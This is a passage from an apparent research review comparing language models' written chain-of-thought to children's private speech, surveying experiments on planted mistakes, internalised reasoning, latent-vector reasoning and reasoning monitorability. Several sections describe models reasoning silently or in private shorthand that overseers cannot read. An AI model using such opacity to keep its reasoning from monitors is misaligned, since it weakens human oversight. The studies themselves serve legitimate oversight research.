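A smaller model may have to work out an answer that DeepSeek-R1 can recall from memory. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The probe's accuracy for the smallest model started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, whereas for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it was high almost from the start. The results for the three models in between were similar to one another.

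This suggests that difficulty should be measured relative to the model, as psychologists measure a puzzle's difficulty relative to the child. But the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave erratic results from layer to layer, so some of the low early accuracy may be due to the probes.

### Planting mistakes in easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu's experiment with planted mistakes tests the effect of the text more directly. Gemma-2-9B followed the mistake to a wrong answer in 27.8% of continuations overall, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 3.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Without planted mistakes, the model got 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% of these questions right, so it followed mistakes more often on the tasks that were harder for it.

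But the planted mistakes were not the same. On the word problems, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other tasks they inserted false statements, for example that a wrong option was clearly correct. They therefore ran the missing combinations, using multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task:

| Planted mistake | School word problems | Multi-step arithmetic |
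|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of mistake did more damage on the harder task. Jia and Mu then fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations to explain the variation in following mistakes by difficulty and kind of mistake. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, the kind of mistake for 0.8%, and the combination of the two for 0.4%.

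These percentages exaggerate how much difficulty matters. The hardest level in the regression consisted only of arithmetic problems with changed numbers, so the regression can't show whether the mistakes did so much damage there because the problems were hard or because the changed numbers were part of the calculation. The table suggests that both mattered. On multi-step arithmetic, a changed number misled the model more than three times as often as a false statement did. Jia and Mu also entered the two factors into the regression in the opposite order, but this doesn't separate their effects.

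The size of the numerical mistake made little difference. Adding just 1 to a number misled the model 68.1% of the time on the arithmetic and 6.1% on the word problems. We would expect this if the model carries the written number into its next step, but not if the text only accompanies an answer it has already worked out.

Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects to be their cleanest evidence, because the format and the kinds of mistake were the same across subjects. Gemma followed 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology, where it normally got 93% of questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right.

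The highest rate, 53.7%, was in a subject called global facts. It came from only 54 continuations, but it suggests that text can influence a model's answer without being useful. Questions about global facts mostly test recall, so the model probably didn't need the text to hold intermediate results. Its answers may just have been uncertain, and so easily changed. A student who only vaguely remembers the population of Brazil may believe a wrong figure in her notes, even if writing notes wouldn't have helped her remember it. Hard questions may therefore make a model's answers easier to change as well as make the model more dependent on its working, and only this dependence supports the scaffold reading.

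The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are also too high. Two people checked 35 continuations that the automatic scoring had counted as following the mistake and found that 40% had recovered from it. In a small random sample, they estimated the true rate of following the mistake at zero on the word problems, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, which is the same order as the automatic scoring gave but a smaller increase.

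### A weaker pattern in a reasoning model

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, and on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often each model followed a planted mistake, with its normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | School word problems | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
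| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

On every task, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed mistakes more often, as would be expected if difficulty is relative to the model. The reasoning model was an exception, since it was the least accurate of the three on the word problems but rarely followed mistakes there. Jia and Mu think its training gave it a stronger habit of checking its work.

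A simpler explanation may be that Jia and Mu planted mistakes only in the tidier steps that the reasoning model writes after its private thinking. If the thinking was still part of the model's input, the model could still use its unaltered working. To find out whether the thinking matters more on hard problems, they would have to plant mistakes in the thinking itself.

### What a correction shows

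In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models at five points in their reasoning and inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia or the beginning of reasoning about another topic. The models nearly always recovered, and larger models generally did so more reliably.

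The text still had an effect, since the models often reacted to the interruption. After a passage about slavery appeared in the middle of a number puzzle, one model wrote that this was about the Civil War and that it should refocus. Expressions of doubt, which normally made up about 15% of sentences, became much more common just after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. The reasoning also grew longer, by 53% to 665% after a Wikipedia passage, depending on the model.

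A model that corrects a mistake must have processed the text containing it, and the mistake changes what the model writes next. So recovery is evidence that the text has some effect, even though the answer stays the same. But it doesn't show that the model depended on the damaged step, because to correct "3 + 4 = 6" the model must be able to get 7 from somewhere else. Recovery was also unsurprising here, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved.

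Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the reasoning, even though the paraphrases preserved its meaning. They contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, in several cases writing about 60% less. Adding the word "Wait" after an interruption often helped. On logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the interruption was an early switch to an unrelated topic. The wording can therefore affect the answer, though much of the effect may come from how much the model goes on to write.

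Models sometimes recover from a mistake without correcting it in their written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in the thinking of three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In 55% to 78% of cases on school word problems, the thinking reached a wrong conclusion without any correction, but the model still gave the right final answer. The thinking contained an open correction in fewer than 6% of cases. On harder mathematics, silent recovery still happened in 41% to 59% of cases.

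The models might have solved the problem again as they wrote the final answer, without using the thinking. To check this, Phan and colleagues hid the original question, so that the models had only the damaged thinking to work from, and silent recovery still occurred. In that version at least, the right answer must have come from the undamaged parts of the text. So when Jia and Mu's models passed over a mistake without mentioning it, they may still have used the written reasoning.

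The same models almost never recovered from their own mistakes. When their own reasoning was wrong, the final answer was right in at most 1.9% of all cases. A model may easily spot a planted "3 + 4 = 6" because it would never have written it, but treat its own mistakes as correct. Tests with planted mistakes may therefore understate how much models depend on their reasoning in ordinary use.

### Hard problems without edited text

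Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided planting anything. They stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of their reasoning, had them continue 50 times, and counted how often they reached the same final answer as in the original run. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to this chance:

advantage = P(same answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given the text before the step)

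In one geometry problem, a step that uncovered a sign error raised the chance of a correct answer from about 0.52 to 0.94. An earlier step that began similarly, by suggesting there might be an error, did not change it.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they could be confident that it raised or lowered the chance by more than 0.1. Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of steps for the smallest model. But at least one appeared in almost every response to problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and less often in responses to school word problems and an easier set of competition problems.

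This is good evidence that the content of the text matters on hard problems. All 50 continuations start from the same text and differ only in which tokens the software randomly picks. If the answer were already fixed, what the model wrote next would make little difference. Extra computation alone can't explain the result either, since the other continuations also had room for more steps.

It is weaker evidence that the text matters less on easy problems. A model might track the swapped cups perfectly by writing down their order after every swap. Its chance of success would be 100% from the start, so no line would have any advantage, yet the model may be unable to answer without those lines. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a necessary step can have zero advantage. But they also found that larger models, and models in thinking mode, more often had a good chance of success from the first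 step, and concluded that these models had effectively solved the problem before they began. They measured the chance of succeeding after writing out the reasoning, so a good chance at the first step doesn't show that the model had already solved the problem.

### Larger models

Jia and Mu did not test any model with 70 billion parameters or more, so their result may not apply to leading models. Lanham and colleagues' older experiment on a 175-billion-parameter model is consistent with their result, since cutting the model's reasoning changed far more answers to algebra problems than to school science questions. Boppana and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B are also consistent with it, but they concern when the answer becomes readable, not what happens when someone changes the text.

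Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed the written reasoning of models with up to about a trillion parameters. They altered the numbers in a step by 1 to 3, forced the model to answer straight after that step, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then scored the step by averaging the sizes of the two changes. If the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.88 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.30 to 0.20 with them altered, the step's score would be (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06.

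A step counted as decorative if its score was 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that larger models reach their answers sooner.

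The difference in tasks may explain this. A larger model knows more facts, so it can answer more exam questions from memory, but it may still have to write out a long calculation. The two measures also differ, because a model can settle on an answer early and still be swayed by a changed number later. Zhao and colleagues' score also probably counts some useful steps as decorative. Right after an early step in a long calculation, the model may be unable to give the right answer whatever numbers the step contains, so changing them makes no difference to the score. Consistent with this, they found that later steps tended to score higher.

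But many low-scoring steps do seem unnecessary. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. So even on problems where a large model depends on its written reasoning, it may need only some of the steps.

### Problems beyond the model's reach

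A model's written reasoning may become more useful as problems get harder only up to a point. Fernyhough and Fradley found that children talked most on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and little on the hardest. Language models, however, often keep writing when a problem is too hard, as Palod and colleagues' model did on empty grids. In that case, the amount of text would keep rising with difficulty even after its usefulness began to fall.

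Most of these experiments could not detect such a fall. Jia and Mu, like von Recum and colleagues, used only problems that the models had already solved. On a problem that a model nearly always gets wrong, a planted mistake can barely lower accuracy. Researchers could instead supply a correct intermediate step and see whether the model uses it.

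## Whether models learn to do without written reasoning

Vygotsky thought that as children grow up, their talk to themselves gets shorter and goes silent but still serves the same purpose. He attributed to Piaget the view that the talk disappears and the child loses nothing.

Both theories predict that a model will write less as it improves, so observing this would not show which is right. A better test is to compare two models that answer without writing any reasoning, one trained with written steps and the other only on questions and answers. If Vygotsky's account applies, the first should do better, because it can now do in its layers what it used to do in text. If the written steps never contributed anything, the second should do just as well.

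### Removing the steps one at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a small model to write its working before the answer. They then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples and trained the model some more. They repeated this with each following token until only the question and answer remained.

In their example, 12 × 34, the working splits the product into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model reads and writes all numbers backwards, which makes the digits easier to predict, so the working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4".

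| Stage | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 8 0 4 |

Let *x* be the question, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ the tokens of the written reasoning, and *y* the answer. Training at first minimises −log P(*y*, *z*₁…*z*ₘ | *x*). After the first *s* tokens are removed, it minimises −log P(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁…*z*ₘ | *x*).

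Deng and colleagues had to remove the written reasoning gradually. On seven-digit multiplication, they removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data, and the model did worse when they removed sixteen. It also did worse when they removed steps from the end instead of the beginning, perhaps because the early steps depend only on the question, while the last ones depend on everything before them.

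They used GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, and trained it on 808,000 problems of each size:

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The two middle columns both describe models that answer immediately, so the written stage accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. For nine-digit numbers, the written working was 246 tokens long, and the model that no longer wrote it answered 11 times faster than the one that did.

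Deng and colleagues point out that written steps help a model learn during training and let it store intermediate results while it answers. Here the model needed the steps to learn multiplication but not to perform it afterwards. This makes sense because multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so a transformer's layers can in principle do it in parallel. The model trained on answers alone probably failed because it never learned the method, not because it had too few layers.

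The same training achieved less on harder or more varied problems. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not absorb all the steps, although it still got over 70% right after losing enough of them to run four times as fast. On school word problems, every model did better than with answers alone but worse than with written steps:

| Model | Answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
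|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The two GPT-2 models kept about two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning, Mistral kept less than half, and Phi-3 kept almost none. One reason may be that a single method solves every multiplication problem, while each word problem needs its own sequence of steps.

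### Whether the silent steps are the same steps

Vygotsky believed that older children who looked at a problem in silence were going through the same operations younger children went through aloud. GPT-2 Small's high accuracy, however, doesn't show that it still computes 48 and 360 internally to get 408. It may have learned a different method that the written steps only helped it find.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, in which one model writes out its steps and another learns to predict the first model's internal activity from the question alone. The paper likens the result to people who know a concept so well that they leap to the conclusion, though such people may be skipping the steps rather than taking them silently. The method was less successful than gradual removal, scoring 97% on four-digit multiplication but only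 10% on five-digit.

A theoretical result suggests that a model's silent method can differ from its written one. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For eight bits, a model can work out the parity of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight. In writing, it has to produce these seven results one after another. The proof uses a training scheme that removes the written results one level at a time, so that the model learns to compute the results within each level in parallel, which takes three rounds instead of seven steps.

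In this scheme a blank token replaces each step the model used to write, so the model loses only the content of those steps and keeps the extra room for computation that filler tokens provide.

### Replacing words with vectors

A model can also work through a sequence of steps without writing them in words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Coconut feeds the output of the model's last layer, a vector (a long list of numbers), straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token.

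Each vector goes through all the layers again, so Coconut can carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than a model that answers immediately. A vector can also carry much more information than a token. For example, a model that reaches a fork while searching for a route has to write "left" or "right", but a vector can represent both. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut explores several possible next steps at once in this way, and that it beats written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search.

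So the intermediate results don't have to be in words. This counts against the view that language itself is what helps, but not against the scaffold reading in general, since the vectors still seem to help through the information they carry. In one respect Coconut is closer to inner speech than Deng and colleagues' model is, because it still produces something at each step that it then responds to, though people can't read it.

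Deng and colleagues' comparison with answers-only training is the better guide to whether a written stage makes a model better at answering silently. Coconut's advantage over written reasoning doesn't show whether it does, but models like Coconut usually learn from written steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related system, CODI, in which a model learns both to give the right answer and to match the internal activity of a teacher that reasons in words. In that paper, both CODI and Coconut were trained on data that included written reasoning.

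It is unclear whether such designs will replace written reasoning in leading models. The 25 experts interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), disagreed about this, among other questions.

### What current models can solve without writing

Leading models have become much better at answering without written reasoning, though most still write out their reasoning. In Greenblatt's arithmetic tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than the older GPT-4o when both had to answer immediately.

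AISI, which tests models before their release, found a larger jump in 2026. It described the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and in a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). The researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, and that no model tested before it had got beyond about six minutes.

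The 40 minutes is an estimate of how hard the problems are for people. It does not mean Astra silently takes all the steps a student would write down, because a student may spend half an hour trying approaches that fail, while a model that recognises the type of problem can go straight to an approach that works.

Questions that chain several facts are a stricter test, because the model can't look up the second fact until it has found the first. An example is asking how many letters are in the name of the river through the capital of a composer's home country. Astra is far better than its predecessor at answering such questions immediately, and can sometimes handle four or five links. But it still misses some that a person who knew the facts could answer in a couple of minutes, so its 40-minute result on mathematics doesn't apply to every kind of problem.

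Written reasoning remains useful even when models get much better at solving problems without it. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could write out its reasoning. Most likely, models can now solve a wider range of problems without writing, and writing still helps with problems outside that range.

### Where the silent skill comes from

If Vygotsky's account applied to these models, they should get better at silent reasoning by practicing written reasoning. The evidence from OpenAI suggests that the improvement comes instead from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The model learns to write long chains of thought for reward only after that. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as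 someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and that some changes to model design also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence from several sources and found the same strong correlation.

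draganover goes further and says that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to more silent ability. A correlation across models can't fully support that, because developers who lower perplexity often do so with more layers, more parameters and more data, and any of these might improve silent reasoning separately. But it does suggest that much of the skill is in place before a model gets any reward for written reasoning.

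One of the design changes is looping, in which a model runs the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This gives it more sequential steps without more text. It should also help with chains of facts, because a fact the model finds in a high layer can return to a lower one on the next loop. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped model, but OpenAI disputes the report, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). If the report is right, Astra's jump may come more from its design than from anything it learned to do silently through practice.

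Extra steps inside a model do not necessarily lead it to write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of these steps, called loops, in two Ouro models and tested them on eight tasks. When the loops increased from four to eight, the length of the written reasoning stayed about the same on most tasks. The models may have kept writing text they no longer needed, because the change did not reward them for being brief, or the text may have done something that the loops could not.

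### Shorter and stranger text

Vygotsky noticed that private speech changes before it disappears, becoming so abbreviated that other people can't follow it. Some models' reasoning has changed in similar ways. According to Mills, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend this.

Astra has also used a private notation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra wrote each game's rules as logical statements and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

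Shorthand like this resembles the seven-year-old's "red... top", but it hardly suggests that the model is learning to do without written reasoning. In the cups problem, "E C D A B" is already shorthand, and a model can't get the next line right without it. A notation for the state of a game would be useful in the same way, even if a reader couldn't understand it. Terse or unreadable text can therefore be as necessary as clear prose, or as useless. To find out which, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model's performance changes.

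Training can also make written reasoning more or less useful to readers. DeepSeek's developers used training to make R1's reasoning more readable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a model whose reasoning had become less informative because training had compressed it. They then trained the model further, rewarding reasoning that was informative about the model's output.

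They measured this by mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. The model's reasoning removes the whole bit if it always lets the reader predict the answer, and none of it if it reads the same whichever answer follows.

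The extra training made the compressed reasoning more informative again. In models whose reasoning had not deteriorated, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. A change of reward was enough to reverse the compression, whereas a child whose private speech has become inner speech doesn't normally go back to talking aloud in full sentences. Terse reasoning in a model may therefore show only what its training rewarded, not how far the model has developed.

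### A model whose writing became more useful

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through the later stages of its training and found no shift towards working without written reasoning. The model's developers have published saved versions, or checkpoints, from each stage. The model learned first to imitate example responses, then to prefer responses that a judge had rated more highly, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to get verifiably right answers.

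Dalton gave each checkpoint 384 addition problems with numbers of two, four or six digits. In one version the model had to give only the answer, and in the other it reasoned step by step first. The table covers the problems on which the checkpoint finished its response both ways:

| Checkpoint after | Problems | Answer only | With written reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
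| Preference training | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the gain of 6.2 points after reinforcement learning was statistically significant. That alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning made writing more useful, because one gain can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly. Dalton therefore compared the first and last checkpoints on the 290 problems that both had finished. Writing added 2.4 points at the first checkpoint, after imitation, and 6.2 at the last, after reinforcement learning. The difference of 3.8 points was not significant (p = 0.255, 95% confidence interval −2.1 to 9.7).

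On those 290 problems, the two checkpoints were almost equally accurate when they gave only the answer, at 86.6% and 86.9%. If the model had been learning to do in its layers the reasoning it used to write out, this accuracy should have risen.

The final checkpoint also often failed to stop writing. It finished both versions of only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems, whereas the first checkpoint finished 127. The 6.2 points therefore measure how much reasoning helps when the model finishes it, and exclude the cases where it kept writing without reaching an answer.

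#### Exchanging the reasoning

Better evidence that the writing improved comes from swapping reasoning between the three checkpoints. Dalton took 77 problems for which all three had written complete reasoning, gave each piece of reasoning to each checkpoint as if that checkpoint had written it, and asked for the answer. This made nine combinations of writer and reader.

Accuracy depended more on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning than on which one used it. Given the same reasoning, all three checkpoints were about equally accurate, and all three did best with reasoning from the final checkpoint. Later training seems to have taught the model to write more useful reasoning rather than to make better use of the reasoning it was given.

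However, the reasoning may have been useful only because it contained the answer. Reasoning about an addition problem often ends with the sum, which a checkpoint given that reasoning could copy. Dalton acknowledges that the checkpoints may have calculated from the reasoning, checked their own results against it, or extracted an answer. If they copied the answer, the exchange shows only that the final checkpoint's reasoning ended with the right sum more often.

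#### Carries in the text and in the layers

Dalton also looked at carries, the 1s that pass from one column to the next. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens. When Dalton blocked the final checkpoint from attending to a line that used a carry, it made no more mistakes in that column than with a random line blocked. But when Dalton also blocked the line before, where the model had worked out the carry, the digit changed significantly more often than with a random pair of lines blocked.

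In the first case, the model had probably recovered the carry from the earlier line. A test that removes one line at a time would have made both lines seem unnecessary. But removing both lines also affected other digits, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect.

Probes could read the carries from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. To find out whether the model used this information, Dalton tried to change it. In each test problem, switching a carry on or off should have changed only one digit of the answer. For example, a carry into a column with 4 and 3 turns a 7 into an 8.

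None of three methods for altering the model's activity reliably produced the expected answer. Pushing the activity in the direction the probes had identified did not work. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap between two problems gave the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for the first checkpoint and 12.5% for the last. Copying the activity at eight tokens from one problem to another gave the expected answer in none of 64 cases.

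These failures don't settle whether the model carries when it adds without written working. It may spread the carry information over more of its activity than the methods could reach, or it may add numbers in a way that doesn't depend on a carry. Dalton's probes show that the information is there, but not that the model has internalised the written procedure. To show that, someone would have to change a carry inside the model and get the digit that the change predicts.

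Dalton studied one fairly small model, in a version its developers had trained to be brief, and tested it mostly on one kind of arithmetic problem. On subtraction, the importance of the lines about borrowing changed less between checkpoints than that of the lines about carrying. The study is a counterexample to the idea that models always learn to do without written reasoning, but it does not establish that reinforcement learning generally makes them depend on it more.

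### Where the comparison with children breaks down

A trend from one language model to the next is more like a difference between people than a change in one person. A child who talks to herself at four and has stopped by eight is still the same child. Claude Opus 4.5 was not developed from GPT-4o, which a different company built, and even a single company's models may differ in their layers, data and design. Boppana and colleagues' finding that probes can read the answer earlier in larger models has the same limitation.

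Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 and Dalton's Olmo-3 are better parallels, since each is a single model that changed through training. GPT-2 stopped writing out its reasoning because the researchers deleted the steps from its training examples, while Olmo-3, whose training rewarded right answers, continued to write.

Children have reasons to stop talking to themselves aloud, since it is slow and other people can hear them. A model under reinforcement learning is rewarded for its answer, and unless its developers penalise length, writing more doesn't lower the reward. If writing makes a right answer even slightly more likely, training will tend to preserve it, however capable the model becomes. Developers also choose how much a model writes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons little. A model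 may therefore write little just because its developer found it cheaper to use a larger model.

The order of development may differ too. In Vygotsky's theory, the outward stage must come first, but the link with perplexity suggests that models acquire considerable silent skill before they are trained to reason at length. This is possible, since one of Prystawski and colleagues' small transformers learned to answer without ever writing intermediate steps.

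However, pretraining data includes many worked solutions written by people, and a model that learns to predict them token by token is in effect practising writing them. The data also includes textbooks that skip the easy lines, so the model has to predict the next line without them. These gaps might have much the same effect as Deng and colleagues' deletions, except that the reasoning is other people's rather than the model's own. That would be closer to Vygotsky's view that a child's methods start out in conversation with others, but a correlation with perplexity can't show whether the gaps have this effect.

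## Experiments that would separate the readings

The most direct comparison between a language model's self-talk and children's cannot show which reading is right. In the study by Liang, Tay and Dennis, the mix of GPT-4o's remarks during imaginary block play correlated strongly with one sample of children's talk and hardly at all with another. The two samples of children correlated with each other at only 0.13, which the researchers attributed to the difference in tasks. Because these two groups of three- and four-year-olds barely resemble each other on this measure, the model's resemblance to one of them is weak evidence that it talks like a child. The comparison also provides no evidence that talking helps the model perform.

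### Why similar talk may do different work

The correlations depend only on how often each kind of remark occurs, not on when it occurs or whether it changes what the speaker does next. Shuffling GPT-4o's remarks into a random order would leave both correlations unchanged, even though a plan that comes after an action cannot guide it.

GPT-4o's training could explain the resemblance even if the talk has no use. Writers have to describe a scene for readers who cannot see it, and Liang, Tay and Dennis think this is why nearly half of the model's remarks described the surroundings or the task.

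A small second test by Liang, Tay and Dennis came closer to addressing whether a model's remarks to itself help it perform. They asked an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, to recall lists of 100, 200 or 300 items. It sometimes added remarks such as "as best you can", which it never did with lists of seven. This looks like the increase in children's talk on harder tasks, but a list of 300 items also gives a model far more chances to produce stray text. To show that the remarks affected recall, the researchers would have had to compare recall with and without them.

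Even when reasoning affects the answer, it is hard to tell from the text which steps matter. After measuring the effect of each step in their maths experiments, Du and colleagues trained other models to identify the consequential steps by reading. In solutions that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% of the steps these models rated most likely to be consequential actually were. Allowing for noise in the measurements, a perfect judge would have scored about 72%.

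### What each reading predicts

Changing the text is more informative than reading it. The table gives the predictions for a problem that a model usually solves when it writes out its reasoning:

| Change | Scaffold | By-product | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | Accuracy falls | No change | Accuracy falls |
| Filler of equal length | Accuracy falls about as far as with no reasoning | No change | No change |
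| One altered step | The answer changes to fit the step, unless the model corrects it | No change | No change |
| Reasoning from another run or model, cut off before its answer | The answer follows the new reasoning | The model keeps its own answer | No change if the new reasoning is equally long |
| Forced early answer | Accuracy jumps when the text reaches a result that the answer needs | The model gives its final answer from the start | Accuracy rises with the number of tokens, whatever they say |

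The first two rows would be enough to separate the readings if each effect were all or nothing. But a model may get part of the benefit from filler, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, and the other rows help show whether the rest comes from the text's content.

The results also depend on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic problems, but barely changed it on a task about social situations (89.8% without reasoning, 88.6% with it). A researcher who tested only one of these tasks would draw the wrong general conclusion.

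The same paper describes the reverse experiment, which changes the model's internal state and lets it write freely. On a question about sport, pushing the internal activity towards "yes" made a model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and change its answer to match. The internal state clearly shaped the text, but the false statement may then have helped to produce the answer. To test this, researchers could push the activity in the same way while keeping the original text.

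#### Testing the tests

Researchers can check such methods on models when they already know how those models use their written reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, made several such models by retraining Olmo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle. One model found the answer in its prompt but wrote reasoning anyway, so the reasoning was a by-product. Another learned to write reasoning for a different kind of puzzle, so only the extra tokens could help it.

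They scored how much each model needed its text by comparing *p*₁, the probability of its answer after its own reasoning, with *p*₀, the probability of the same answer without any:

necessity = (log *p*₁ − log *p*₀) / −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₀)

A second score uses the same formula but replaces the reasoning with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues report that their scores distinguished the models.

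But the formula can exaggerate small effects. The score is 0.91 if removing the reasoning cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, and still 0.83 if it cuts the probability only from 0.99 to 0.90. Anyone using the score should also report the two probabilities.

The experiment also lacked a model known to rely on the content of its reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume their ordinary model did. The small transformers that Li and colleagues trained to track rearrangements would be a better choice, since they could do little more than guess without their written steps.

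### Four ways to get a misleading result

**The edited text is unlike the model's own.** A model may ignore a planted mistake because it would never have made that mistake itself. Jia and Mu reply that models often have to continue from text they did not write, such as a faulty search result. They also found that when a model gave a wrong answer, it tended to reuse words from the planted mistake, so it had probably taken in the content. These are good reasons to use planted mistakes to test whether text can mislead a model, but weaker reasons to use them to learn what the model's own steps do.

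**The model has another way to reach the answer.** If someone deletes a line of a cups solution, the model can work that line out again from the line above and the next swap, even if it used the line in the original run.

A model's written reasoning may state a subtotal in three places, so that deleting one of them changes nothing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover from the removal of a single important step, and attributes this to redundancy in the text. Its main experiments therefore keep a few steps and delete the rest. This can show that those steps are enough to produce the answer, but not that the model relied on them when it had the whole text.

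Telling a model to answer at once removes the written reasoning, but it also changes the prompt, which may put the model in a worse state to answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) altered a single internal state at the end of such a prompt, before the model wrote anything. Over 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing. Some of the accuracy lost by suppressing reasoning may therefore be due to the starting state.

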